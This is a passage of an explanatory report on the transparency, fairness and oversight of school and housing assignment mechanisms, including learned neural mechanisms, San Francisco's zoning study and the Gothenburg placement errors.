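New York City gives families an estimate of their chances before they apply. New York City Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer* explains that economists affiliated with MIT's Blueprint Labs re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times with small changes in the applications. They counted how often students with each combination of characteristics got into each programme. Families see a chance rated low, medium or high, meaning about 1, 50 or 99 per cent. The city advises them to rank programmes in their true order of preference and to list at least 12.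 About 98 per cent of students who list 12 get an offer from their list. A family left without an offer may have needed a longer list, but a different order would not have helped.

A lottery number can help families decide which schools to research. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) recommends telling families their numbers in advance where they can list only a limited number of schools, and supports this with laboratory experiments. New York has given families their numbers in advance since 2022. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, show that this practice can also do harm.

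Telling families their lottery numbers before they apply can lower the total value they get from their places. Suppose two families can each apply to only one of two schools, A and B, which have one seat each. Family 1 values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and Family 2 values them at 0.55 and 0.45. If neither knows its number, Family 2 applies to B rather than risk being rejected from A, and both get in. If Family 2 knows it has the better number, it takes A and gains 0.1, while Family 1 gets B and drops from 0.9 to 0.1. An authority that only wants to explain its results could reveal the numbers after the match, though families would then have to trust that nobody had changed them.

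### Checking that everyone faced the same rule

Students who know their own priority and the cut-offs can check their own results. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* distinguishes this check from the harder problem of checking whether the authority used the rule it promised.

Suppose Family 1 prefers school A and Family 2 prefers school B, but A gives Family 2 priority and B gives Family 1 priority. Deferred acceptance (DA) gives both families their first choice. If the authority secretly swaps the two assignments, each family sees that its preferred school went to someone with higher priority. Each will assume that the other family wanted that school, and neither will notice anything wrong unless they compare lists. Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, proves that an authority that has announced DA can depart from it undetected only by using another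 rule that always produces stable assignments. Families can therefore detect justified envy and waste, but not this kind of swap. If a single lottery sets the priority order at every school, DA becomes random serial dictatorship (RSD), and at least one participant can detect any departure.

Reserved seats make it harder for students to check their assignment against a cut-off. Suppose a school's cut-off is 600 points for open seats and 560 for seats reserved for one group. A student from that group with 620 points meets both and cannot tell which kind of seat they took. Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions*, recommend a rule under which students take a reserved seat only if they could not get an open one, so this student would know that theirs was open. They mention a family in Shenzhen who reportedly discovered in 2025 that a reserved seat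 they thought was their daughter's had gone to an ineligible student. Chalkbeat's *Middle and high school admissions season is here* (2024) explains that some New York schools also reserve seats, for example for low-income students. Those schools would need a separate cut-off for each type of seat.

### What learned mechanisms leave unexplained

NeuralSD computes an order from public attributes, so an authority could tell each family its position. Suppose a family was 412th and the last seat at school A went to the family in 380th place. That explains the rejection as well as a cut-off does, and the family could not have got into A by ranking schools differently. But the family may ask why it was 412th. New York can cite a priority group and a random number. NeuralSD's network compares each participant's attributes with everyone else's, so a family's score can change just because different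 people applied. The authority could add that the network learned to order families from past assignments the authority considered right, but that would not explain this family's position.

An authority using MenuNet can answer very well when a family asks what it could have done differently. The authority can calculate the family's chances under every possible list, as in the earlier example with schools A and B, and show that none would have been better than the honest one. It cannot easily explain why a school was available with a particular probability, because the network computed that probability from the other students' rankings, the schools' priorities and the capacities. It also cannot point to a cut-off, because MenuNet allows some justified envy.

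EMERGENT produces a whole matching from everyone's rankings and a series of random draws, so a family gets neither a position nor a menu. The authority could estimate the family's chances by rerunning the model many times. For Family 1 in the first example, whose true ranking is A, C, B, an exact sampler at T = 1 gives a 29 per cent chance of A, 67 per cent of C and 4 per cent of B.

However, if Family 1 asked what it could have done differently, a truthful answer would show it how to raise its chance of A by lying. Claiming to like C least would have raised that chance to 45 per cent, but it would also have raised the family's chance of B, its real last choice. The network of Ravindranath and colleagues has the same problem. It outputs each person's chances, but a false preference list would sometimes have improved them.

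### Feature importance and counterfactuals

Feature importance, a common way to explain a model's prediction, divides the credit for a result among the inputs. It suits a housing risk score that depends only on one applicant's records, but is a poor fit for an assignment. The same family with the same attributes can get a school one year and miss it the next, and those attributes cannot explain the difference.

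Including the other applicants in the calculation doesn't help much. Suppose 500 applicants with higher priority than the family all want the one seat left at a school. Removing any one of them would not get the family in, so a method that removes one applicant at a time gives all 500 an importance of zero. The Shapley value, a standard measure that averages each applicant's effect over every order in which the applicants could be added, gives each of them an importance of 1/500. A cut-off gives the same information in one number, without revealing anything about the individual applicants.

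A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. A cut-off provides one that is accurate for each person alone but can mislead as advice to many. If 100 people apply for ten homes and the cut-off is a score of 81, the authority can truthfully tell each of the 90 who missed out that a higher score would have got them a home. If all of them raise their scores, 90 people will still miss out. Where one person's report affects many others, the authority has to rerun the whole match to find out what a change would have done, as the economists did for New York's forecasts.

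Some true counterfactuals would be absurd as advice. A recent detention adds five points on the new Los Angeles housing questionnaire, so someone who fell four points short of the supportive housing flag would have received it if the police had recently detained them.

The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) describes a method that suits assignments better, in which the person proposes a different outcome and the authority explains its drawbacks. In the DA example with three families, Family 1 could learn that giving it A would take the place from Family 3, which has higher priority there. This method can also expose a weak assignment. EMERGENT may give Families 2 and 3 each other's first choice, and if they asked to swap, the authority could not name a drawback.

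### What people learn from a description

Families also need to understand a mechanism well enough to report their preferences honestly. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested five ways of describing DA on 542 people recruited online and at Cornell University. Each person received one description and some training, then played ten rounds of DA against three computerised participants for four prizes worth different amounts of money. Afterwards, they answered 18 questions about what a different ranking could have brought them and how best to rank the prizes.

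| Description | Score on the test | Rounds with an honest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| How DA works, step by step | 56% | 56% |
| How DA works, step by step, using a menu | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Only the fact that there is a menu | 71% | 59% |

Teaching people the deferred acceptance procedure did not teach them that ranking their options truthfully is in their interest. After training on the usual step-by-step description, 76 per cent worked out an assignment correctly at the first attempt, but their group scored about the same on a test of whether they understood this as people who had learned almost nothing about the rule. The most successful description left out the procedure and explained that only the other participants' rankings determine which prizes you can get, and that you get whichever of these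 you ranked highest.

The descriptions changed people's behaviour less than their understanding. The shares of honest rankings have a standard error of about 3 points, so the last description did not clearly lead to more honest rankings than the usual one. But people who scored above roughly 75 to 80 per cent on the test mostly ranked honestly in 80 to 100 per cent of rounds, compared with about half for everyone else. Some of this difference may be because careful people do well at both tasks. The experiment also used prizes and priorities chosen to tempt people to misreport, so the rates may not carry over to school applications.

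*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) introduced the idea of describing a mechanism by its menu. To find a family's menu under DA, the authority leaves the family out and lets the schools propose to the others. The menu consists of the schools that prefer this family to what they were assigned.

In the DA example, suppose the authority leaves out Family 2. School B then proposes to Family 3, which accepts, and A ends up with Family 1. A prefers Family 1 to Family 2, so A is not on Family 2's menu. B prefers Family 2 to Family 3, and C is empty, so the menu is B and C. Family 2 gets B and can see that A was never available, whatever the family wrote on its list.

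Every strategy-proof mechanism, learned or not, has a menu description. A district could therefore explain as easily under NeuralSD as under DA why families should be honest. For MenuNet, it would only have to add that chance decides which schools are on the menu. The same description would be false for EMERGENT, which is not strategy-proof.

Another approach is to change the procedure. According to Gonczarowski and colleagues, the economist Shengwu Li suggested in 2017 that people misreport because they find it hard to reason about everything that might happen. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a person has to choose, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of any alternative. RSD does not meet this standard if families submit lists, because a family that honestly ranks A, B, C might get C, while one that puts B first might get B. It meets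 the standard if families pick in turn, because each can take its favourite of the places left. In Li's laboratory games, people made fewer mistakes when they picked in turn than when they submitted rankings.

A school authority could also run NeuralSD this way, because the order doesn't depend on anyone's ranking. Giving each of 68,000 families one minute would take 47 days without a break. A housing authority with a few vacancies a week could do it easily.

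### Rules that people can read

An authority could also replace the network with a small decision tree, which sorts families into groups by a few yes-or-no questions. Three questions give at most eight groups, so with 68,000 applicants the groups would average at least 8,500 families, and a lottery would have to settle the order within each. This would resemble New York's priority groups and lottery numbers, and the authority could explain cut-offs to families in the same way. The loss in quality might be small, since even a random order came within about two percentage points of NeuralSD's score in the earlier tests.

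The tree should make the assignments itself. If the authority keeps the network and uses the tree only to explain its decisions, some explanations will be wrong. For example, if the tree and the network agree for 95 per cent of 68,000 applicants, 3,400 families will receive a false explanation. A tree is also a poor substitute for MenuNet or EMERGENT, because those networks use everyone's rankings instead of a few facts about one family.

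Readable code can express more than a tree can. Liu and colleagues argue that people can test such code and may be able to prove that it is fair or safe. In their refund problem, a language model that had seen the network's outputs wrote code that kept about three quarters of the network's improvement over the best hand-written rule. But a parent may not understand a rule that a programmer finds readable, so the authority would still need a separate explanation for families.

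Researchers could also use a network only to discover a good rule, and then write that rule down in plain language. The points system for homeless youth designed by Azizi and colleagues reaches a readable rule more directly, by optimising the points within a formula that caseworkers can follow. There is little evidence so far on extracting matching rules from networks. The networks of Ravindranath and colleagues learned rules much like two known ones, RSD and DA, at the two ends of their scale, but nobody appears to have extracted a new one. The written rule would also be a different mechanism from the network, so its designers would have to prove or test its properties again.

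### Whether families understand DA any better

Defenders of learned mechanisms can reply, with good evidence, that most families don't understand DA either. People in the experiment misreported in about half of the rounds even after learning how DA works. Gould reports that former officials who helped set up New York's system admit they got the user experience wrong. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 27 parents and people who help them in two American school districts. It found that turning a family's needs into a ranked list takes time and effort that some families cannot spare. Explaining the algorithm more clearly would not solve that problem.

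However, mistakes are often harmless. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2024) surveyed applicants to Chile's centralised college admissions and found that 40 per cent did not apply to the course they liked best. Only a tenth of those, or 4 per cent of all applicants, would have gained by including it. In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (2025), the same researchers report that personalised information within the admissions platform substantially reduced such mistakes. This suggests that good advice can help applicants even if they never learn how the algorithm works.

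Under DA, the right advice for every family that can list all the schools it would accept is to rank them in its true order of preference. The same advice holds for NeuralSD and MenuNet, so the reply is somewhat persuasive for them. It is less persuasive for EMERGENT, where advice to rank schools honestly will sometimes be wrong.

A family that does not understand a rule can also benefit if someone else can check the result. In 2020, Boston's school district wrongly rejected dozens of students from its exam schools. Möller notes that the error came to light because a tutor noticed that a student's grades did not match the official admissions score. With a published cut-off, a tutor could also check whether that score was high enough. With NeuralSD, the tutor would need the network and every participant's attributes to check a position. With a sampler like EMERGENT, every possible assignment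 has some chance of being drawn, so a single bad result cannot prove that anything went wrong.

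## Fairness between individuals and between groups

Families who doubt their result often compare it with another family's. Two applicants who submit the same ranking and have the same priority at every school should have the same chances. Random serial dictatorship guarantees this, and so does deferred acceptance when a fair lottery breaks ties. A neural network can fail to do so simply because its output depends on the order in which the applicants' files were loaded.

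### Equal treatment and the order of the files

A plain network reads its input as a list of numbers and has separate weights for each position. Suppose two families want the last seat at a school and submit identical applications, each coded as 1. The network multiplies the number in position 1 by 0.9 and the number in position 2 by 0.5 to get the families' scores, then makes each family's chance proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The family in position 1 gets a 60 per cent chance and the other gets 40 per cent. If the clerk swaps the files, the families' chances swap too.

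A designer can prevent this by building a symmetric network, which applies the same weights to every applicant and uses information about the other applicants only in a form that doesn't depend on their order, such as a total or an average. Swapping two applicants in the input then swaps their results and changes nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. Equal treatment follows, because swapping two identical applicants leaves the input unchanged. The results must then stay the same too, so both applicants must have the same chances.

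Averaging a plain network's results over every ordering of the applicants has the same effect, turning chances of 60 and 40 per cent into 50 and 50. A thousand students have too many orderings to run, but the authority can shuffle the files at random and run the network once. Each family's chance before the shuffle is then exactly the average over all orderings. Shuffling also preserves strategy-proofness, because a report that is best under every ordering is best on average. If the files stay in order of arrival, the network may favour early applicants even though nobody decided that it should.

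MenuNet computes a menu of chances for each student from everyone else's rankings. The authority should average the final chances, not these menus. Suppose only school A is available to a student under one ordering, and only school B under the other. Shuffling gives the student each school half the time. If the authority averages the menus instead, A and B are each available with probability 0.5, so a student who ranks A first gets A half the time, B a quarter of the time and no place a quarter of the time.

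Few published designs guarantee equal treatment. Sun and Yokoo use a plain three-layer network for MenuNet and leave "symmetry-aware" designs to future work. They generate each school's priorities by varying a reference ranking of the students. If that reference is the same in every training case, the network could learn to favour students in the input positions that usually have high priority, even in a year when students in other positions have it.

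The two-sided network of Ravindranath and colleagues takes its 32 input numbers in fixed positions, so its design doesn't guarantee that it treats equals equally either. Its penalty on lying doesn't guarantee this, because a fixed queue gives nobody a reason to lie and still puts the same person first every time. EMERGENT's intended probabilities do treat equals equally, because swapping the places of two families with the same ranking leaves the total rank, and therefore the reward, unchanged. However, a trained model may depart from those probabilities.

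NeuralSD scores participants by their attributes, so two families with identical attributes should get the same score. The program then has to break the tie, and if it uses their positions in the file, the same family always chooses first. Families that rank the options identically but have different attributes get different treatment by design. For any of these systems, an auditor can swap two applicants' positions in the file, run the mechanism again and check that only their results have swapped.

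### Envy before and after the draw

Equal treatment does not limit how a mechanism treats families with different priorities. Ruling out justified envy does, but when the outcome is a lottery, an authority can measure such envy either before or after the draw.

Sun and Yokoo give an example in which some unfairness is unavoidable. In a slightly adapted version, a district can open one extra seat at either school A or school B. Student 1 prefers B but has higher priority at A, while Student 2 prefers A but has higher priority at B. If Student 1 gets a seat at B, Student 2 has justified envy. If Student 1 gets a seat at A, the district has wasted a chance to give Student 1 their preferred school without making anyone worse off. The same holds with the students and schools swapped. Sun and Yokoo suggest tossing a coin to decide which student gets their preferred school.

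After the toss, the student left out always has justified envy, because the other student holds a seat at a school where the one left out has higher priority. Before the toss, the two students are in the same position. MenuNet's measure, described earlier, compares the value of each school to a student with that student's expected result before the toss. If each student values their favourite school at 1 and the other school, where they have priority, at 0.5, their expected result is 0.5. The measured envy is therefore zero, even though one student has justified envy after every toss. If they value the other school at 0.8 instead, it exceeds their expected result by 0.3. The other student gets a seat there half the time, so the measured envy is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

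A district that relies on this measure can truthfully tell both families that they had equal chances, even though applicants with lower priority may have got in ahead of them.

### Three ways to spread envy

MenuNet's training penalises envy in three ways. The "egalitarian" penalty is the average of the students' squared envy, so it mainly reduces total envy but counts large values more heavily. The "Rawlsian" penalty, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the worst-off student's envy. The "balanced" penalty is the variance of envy across students, which is zero when everyone has the same amount. The loss function adds the three penalties, using weights the designer chooses, and treats waste the same way.

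The three penalties can favour different results. Suppose a district with four students has three possible plans.

| | Envy of students 1 to 4 | Mean of squares | Highest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0.30, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0225 | 0.30 | 0.0169 |
| Plan Y | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0 | 0.0300 | 0.20 | 0.0075 |
| Plan Z | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |

Plan X has the lowest mean squared envy, although one student has all the envy. Plan Y has the lowest maximum envy. Plan Z has the lowest variance, but every student has more envy under Z than under Y. Penalising variance can therefore make every student worse off.

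With equal weights, Plan Y wins, partly because the highest value is not squared and so is much larger than the other two penalties. Raising the weight on the mean of squares to 15 makes Plan X win, and raising the weight on variance to 12 instead makes Plan Z win. The penalties also overlap. The mean of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so giving the mean of squares and the variance equal weight counts the variance twice.

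The choice between plans also depends on a temperature setting, which is easy to miss. A maximum is awkward to train on, so Sun and Yokoo replace it with the smooth formula τ log Σ exp(envy/τ), which approaches the true maximum as the temperature τ approaches zero. Plan Y scores better at a temperature of 0.01, as it should, but Plan X, the plan with the worst-off student, scores better at a temperature of 1 because the formula behaves more like an average at high temperatures. Sun and Yokoo do not state the temperature or the weights they used.

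None of the three envy penalties protects a student who has the lowest priority at every school. That student can never have justified envy, even if left without a place, because every admitted student has higher priority. In the MenuNet tests, at least 35 per cent of students were left without a place. "Worst-off" here means the student whose priority the mechanism overrides most, who may not be the student in greatest need.

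The elected board that answers for the schools should choose the weights, rather than the engineers, because the weights determine which students bear the unfairness. A board can't be expected to know whether 12 is a good weight for variance, but it can say which of Plans X, Y and Z it prefers. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, makes a similar point about drawing school zones, which is that people often struggle to state their preferences before they see what is feasible. Its example is San Francisco, where researchers spent years showing a school board how different rules would affect different groups of children.

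### Designing zones for San Francisco

San Francisco's school board voted in 2018 to replace its citywide choice system, partly because the schools remained segregated. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2022) worked with the district on a replacement, which they describe in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*. About 5,000 children a year applied for kindergarten places in 159 programmes at 72 schools. Just over half of elementary students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, the usual American measure of poverty in schools, but at more than 70 per cent of schools the share differed from the district average by more than 15 per cent.

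The researchers also found that the district's version of top trading cycles was not strategy-proof, so parents who tried to game it were not necessarily mistaken. The district switched to DA in 2019 on the researchers' advice, but still had to decide what priorities and limits to put into it.

Allman and colleagues used the lists submitted between 2014 and 2018 to estimate a logit choice model, of the kind described earlier, to predict how families would rank schools under new rules. For most families, a programme's score falls by 2.8 times the square root of the distance. If distance is in miles, such a family prefers a school 1 mile away to an otherwise equal school 4 miles away with probability 0.94. The probability drops to 0.82 if the distant school teaches in the family's home language, which adds 1.28 to its score. If the child instead has an older sibling at the distant school, which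 adds 6.44, the family prefers the distant school with probability 0.97.

Applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences under the old system, so the researchers estimated the model again on lists from 2019 and 2020, and the results were similar. They cut every simulated list to seven programmes because that length best reproduced the real assignments of 2018–19. Using one length for everyone hides a difference between groups, since white applicants listed 15.9 programmes on average that year and African American applicants listed 3.4.

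An optimisation program then joined the city's 58 attendance areas into zones, within which families would choose a school. For each area j and zone z, the program decides whether the area belongs to the zone. It maximises y, where every zone must satisfy

total seats − total students ≥ y,

so that the zone with the worst shortage is as well supplied as possible. Other constraints keep zones connected, similar in size and close to the district average on measures of disadvantage. For example, an area where 80 per cent of 100 students qualify for subsidised lunches and one where 30 per cent of 100 do are both far from the district's 52 per cent, but together they come to 55 per cent.

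Zones with four to six schools were too small to overcome neighbourhood segregation. In zones with nine to eleven schools, families travelled further and their choices tended to separate the groups again. The researchers therefore tested a map of nine medium-sized zones.

They also tested diversity reserves, which set aside seats for students from different kinds of neighbourhood. They sorted students into three equal groups by the characteristics of their city block, and reserved seats at each school in proportion to each group's share of the zone's students. In a zone with equal numbers from each group, a school with 60 seats would reserve 20 for each. In the standard version of DA with reserves, students from other groups can take any reserved seats that a group does not fill.

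### What the simulations found

The next table compares the actual 2018–19 assignments with three simulated policies from the 2022 draft. "Priorities" keeps citywide choice but gives students from more disadvantaged blocks priority at every school. A high-poverty school is one where the share of students who qualify for subsidised lunches is more than 15 per cent above the district average.

| | Actual, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones and reserves | Priorities |
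|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American, Latino and Pacific Islander students in high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Average distance to school | 1.39 miles | 1.35 miles | 1.29 miles | 1.91 miles |
| Students within half a mile of school | 34% | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| General programmes where admission depends on a lottery, average per student | – | 5% | 9% | 40% |
| Students with one of their top three choices | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |

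Zones alone reduced segregation only modestly on this measure, and increased it on a wider measure of how evenly schools mix students by socioeconomic status. Adding reserves cut the share of these minority students in high-poverty schools to 11 per cent and kept distances short, but far fewer families got a school they wanted. Priorities achieved the same 11 per cent with more choice, but journeys were longer and it was much less certain where a child would go.

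The first column comes from real lists, many of them short, while the others use lists generated by the choice model, so they are not quite comparable. The simulations also assume that families accept the places they are assigned, but nearly 20 per cent of families who took part in the process ended up at private or charter schools, and more might leave if they had less choice.

The averages also hide differences between minority groups, as the shares of students in high-poverty schools show.

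| | Actual, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones and reserves | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 26% | 16% | 20% | 9% |
| Latino | 29% | 26% | 9% | 11% |
| Asian | 26% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| White | 6% | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Adding reserves to zones helped Latino students greatly but slightly raised the share of African American students in high-poverty schools. African American children made up under 5 per cent of applicants, so the rise amounts to about nine children and is not visible in the combined figure. They also lost the most choice, as the share with a place in one of their top three programmes fell from 94 to 57 per cent under zones and reserves, compared with 85 to 55 per cent for white students. Under Priorities it stayed at 92 per cent. A board that cared most about African American children might therefore prefer Priorities. One that worried about better-off families leaving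 might not, because 19 per cent of students from low-poverty blocks would travel at least 3 miles to a school outside their top four choices under Priorities.

The final version of the study, by Lo, Mentzer and colleagues, appeared in *PNAS* on November 2, 2026. Its abstract, which the economist Alvin Roth (2026) reproduces in *School choice in San Francisco*, reports similar trade-offs for a revised set of policies. Zones with reserves make minority students less concentrated in high-poverty schools and keep journeys short, but reduce choice. Citywide choice with reserves and priority by distance can cut segregation further, but is less predictable. No policy beats another on every aim. The researchers also found that standard indices of spatial segregation capture the average pattern of these trade-offs but miss important variation that appears only in simulations of the assignment.

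### From zones to neighbourhood schools

When the researchers presented the trade-offs to the school board, it ranked diversity first, with short distances and predictability as its other goals. Choice was not a goal. The board approved zones with reserves in December 2020, for use from autumn 2024. The start date later slipped to August 2026, according to Stanford's *Can Redesigning Lottery-Based School Choice Promote Diversity of Enrollment Across a City?*

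The policy never took effect. Maxwell (2026), in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System*, reports that the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits delayed it, and that the board then dropped zones. The two remaining options both guaranteed a place at a neighbourhood school, but Option B let families apply to any other school with room, while Option C limited further applications to citywide programmes such as language immersion.

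On October 13, 2026, the board voted 5–2 for Option C. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72 per cent had said that Option B would meet their needs and 48 per cent had said the same of Option C, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*. The vote sets a direction, and the board is due to vote on the final policy on April 13, 2027. The first children admitted under the new rules would start in autumn 2028.

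Parents who oppose the plan say it could trap children in the south-east of the city, where many families now avoid the nearest school. Roberto Guzman Rivera, a parent at one elementary school, argued that families leave their neighbourhoods because of absenteeism, suspensions and poor reading results, and that the district should deal with these first. Blanca Catalan, a parent organiser, said that neighbourhood schools can give families stability, but that choice must remain an option.

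The district says families find the current process complicated and unpredictable, and almost half of the survey's respondents said Option C would suit them. But officials made most of the public case for it, arguing that the lottery drives families away, and that choice benefits parents with the time to research schools while schools in poorer areas lose students and money. Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found that many parents who dislike the lottery expect to dislike its replacement more.

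Option C resembles a plan that the researchers rejected early on because it did not improve diversity over the existing system in their first simulations. That plan gave each child an automatic place at the neighbourhood school and let them apply elsewhere. Option C allows less choice, and its effect will depend on the new boundaries, which the district has yet to draw, and on whether the district invests in weaker schools as promised.

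Evidence from other cities is mixed. Han studied Seattle's return to neighbourhood schools and estimates that most low-income households there are better off under neighbourhood assignment. In *School Choice and Segregation*, Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026) studied Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco. They found that children offered their first-choice school were more likely to stay in the district, which supports the worry about families leaving. But in their simulations, giving low-income children priority at schools in high-income areas cut segregation substantially, had very little effect on how many families stayed, and did not reduce the overall share of children offered a school they preferred.

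San Francisco's decision also reduces the role of any matching mechanism. Most children would have a place before any ranking, and an algorithm would mainly fill places in the citywide programmes. Better predictions of the trade-offs did not settle the decision, because the new board had different aims from the board that approved zones.

### Legal limits on using race

American school districts that want diverse schools generally cannot assign a child by race. In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007), the US Supreme Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that used individual students' race to decide who could attend certain schools. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, wrote that districts could still consider the make-up of neighbourhoods when drawing attendance zones.

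San Francisco therefore used geography. Allman and colleagues gave each city block a score based on test results, the share of students from underserved ethnic groups, eligibility for subsidised lunches, and neighbourhood income, education and poverty. The district could have used each child's own eligibility for subsidised lunches, but chose not to because of the time needed to verify it.

Using a family's block as a proxy for its income treats some similar families differently. Suppose two blocks have 100 children each, with 60 from low-income families in one and 40 in the other, and the district gives priority to the poorer block. The priority reaches 60 of the 100 low-income children across the two blocks, and 40 children who are not poor. The low-income children in the other block rank behind all of them. The mismatch grows in neighbourhoods where richer families are moving in, which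 is common in San Francisco.

The Supreme Court may soon change what districts can do with such rules. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. Asian American parents sued after Montgomery County, Maryland, changed admissions to selective magnet programmes in four middle schools to widen access. Meltzer (2026, *What a Supreme Court case about magnet school admissions could mean*) notes that the court had declined to hear two similar cases, and that its decision could affect selective admissions in many large urban districts.

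The dispute is partly about which numbers to compare. In *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies*, Modan (2026) reports that the question is whether challengers must first show that a policy harmed a racial group's enrolment rate relative to its share of applicants. Suppose, with invented figures, that Asian American children make up 40 per cent of applicants, and that a new policy lowers their share of places from 60 to 45 per cent. The challengers would lose under that test, because 45 per cent is still above the children's share of applicants. If the court instead allows a comparison with the old policy, the challengers can show that the children's share of places fell by a quarter.

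A ruling for the parents would make it easier to challenge any reform that shifts places between groups, possibly including reserves based on neighbourhood. Challengers to a policy that does not mention race generally also have to show that the authority acted for a racial purpose. With a learned mechanism, the training objective could serve as evidence, because a penalty for racial imbalance in the loss function is a written record of the district's purpose. A school district would find it even harder to defend a rule like the one in the housing study that made Black youth eligible at scores where others were not, because it uses each person's race directly.

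A mechanism can be unfair to racial groups even when race is left out of its data. Addresses and home languages can reveal much of the same information, and a network such as NeuralSD, which learns from past assignments, can reproduce old disparities without anyone intending it. To find out whether it has, a district needs to compare the resulting assignments by race, even if the mechanism does not use race to make them.

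## Public oversight before, during and after use

Comparing results by race or any other characteristic helps only if someone does it before the placements take effect and has the power to stop them. In spring 2020, Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, used an algorithm to allocate school places for the first time, and nobody with the power to stop the placements checked them properly beforehand.

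### The Gothenburg placements

Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose son was one of the children affected, describes the Gothenburg case in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European think tank FEPS. Swedish law gives children the school their parents choose unless this would deprive another child of a place nearby. Where a city uses distance to decide, courts expect it to measure walking or cycling routes. Gothenburg's system measured straight lines, although a large river divides the city. About a hundred children from Majorna, on one bank, got places at schools on the other, a journey by tram, bus and boat. They displaced children who lived near those schools, who in turn displaced others.

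The software's developers had warned the school authority about the straight-line distances. The authority made only a few spot checks before publishing the decisions on April 30, because it worried that administrators who saw the results might alter individual placements. If 5 per cent of placements are wrong, ten random spot checks will miss all the errors 60 per cent of the time. A count of children placed beyond the city's own limit of eight kilometres from home would have found 450. The city began correcting these placements in May, starting with 70 fourth-year pupils, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020).

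Kronblad sued the city and asked the court to review the code rather than her son's placement, because individual appeals cannot correct an error that affects everyone. The court required her to prove that software had made the decisions, but never asked to see the algorithm. She had requested it in about 20 emails without success, according to her shorter article for FEPS (2025). Two higher courts refused to hear her appeals. In March 2021 the city's auditors confirmed that the system had measured distances in straight lines, taken too little account of parents' choices and held wrong addresses for some schools. By then it was too late for about 700 children, who stayed at the wrong schools until the end of lower secondary school.

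The system was not trained on data, and anyone could have understood its main error. A similar error in a learned mechanism would be harder to find, even if the city had handed over the code.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

Annex III of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists high-risk uses. One entry covers systems intended to determine admission to education or to assign people to schools and other institutions. Another covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act's introductory notes mention housing assistance in this context. This second entry probably covers a score that ranks eligible families for public homes, because the score helps determine who is granted a home, even though it does not strictly determine eligibility.

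Article 14 requires designers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment sets out who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. Article 86 gives people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A district that trains its own mechanism has a user's duties and also a developer's, which include technical documentation, accuracy tests and automatic logs.

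Most of these duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in effect since July 27, 2026 postpones the deadlines for some uses, including education. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for Annex III systems is December 2, 2027, and the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain Articles 14 and 27. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part, so it may have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

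The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias. This could help a district compare results between ethnic groups.

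### Whether a lottery counts as AI

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer from their input how to produce an output. Its introductory notes exclude systems that simply carry out rules defined by people. The next table applies this test to the rules in the earlier sections.

| Rule | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|
| RSD, or DA with priorities that people have set | No |
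| RM, using standard optimisation | Probably not |
| DA with priorities from a trained model | Yes, at least the model |
| NeuralSD, MenuNet or EMERGENT | Yes |
| A paper questionnaire whose points a model fitted once | Unclear |
| A fixed program that a language model wrote | Unclear |

The last two are unclear because a model helped to set the rule, but the finished rule consists only of fixed steps. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 count inference while a system is being built as well as while it runs, which suggests that more of these rules could be covered than their simple final form implies.

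A district that replaces DA with a learned mechanism would therefore take on new duties. Gothenburg's system would probably not trigger any of them, since people wrote its rules. The legal category is a poor guide to how much harm a mechanism can do, so a district has good reason to run the same checks on learned and hand-written mechanisms.

### Data protection, admissions codes and housing rules

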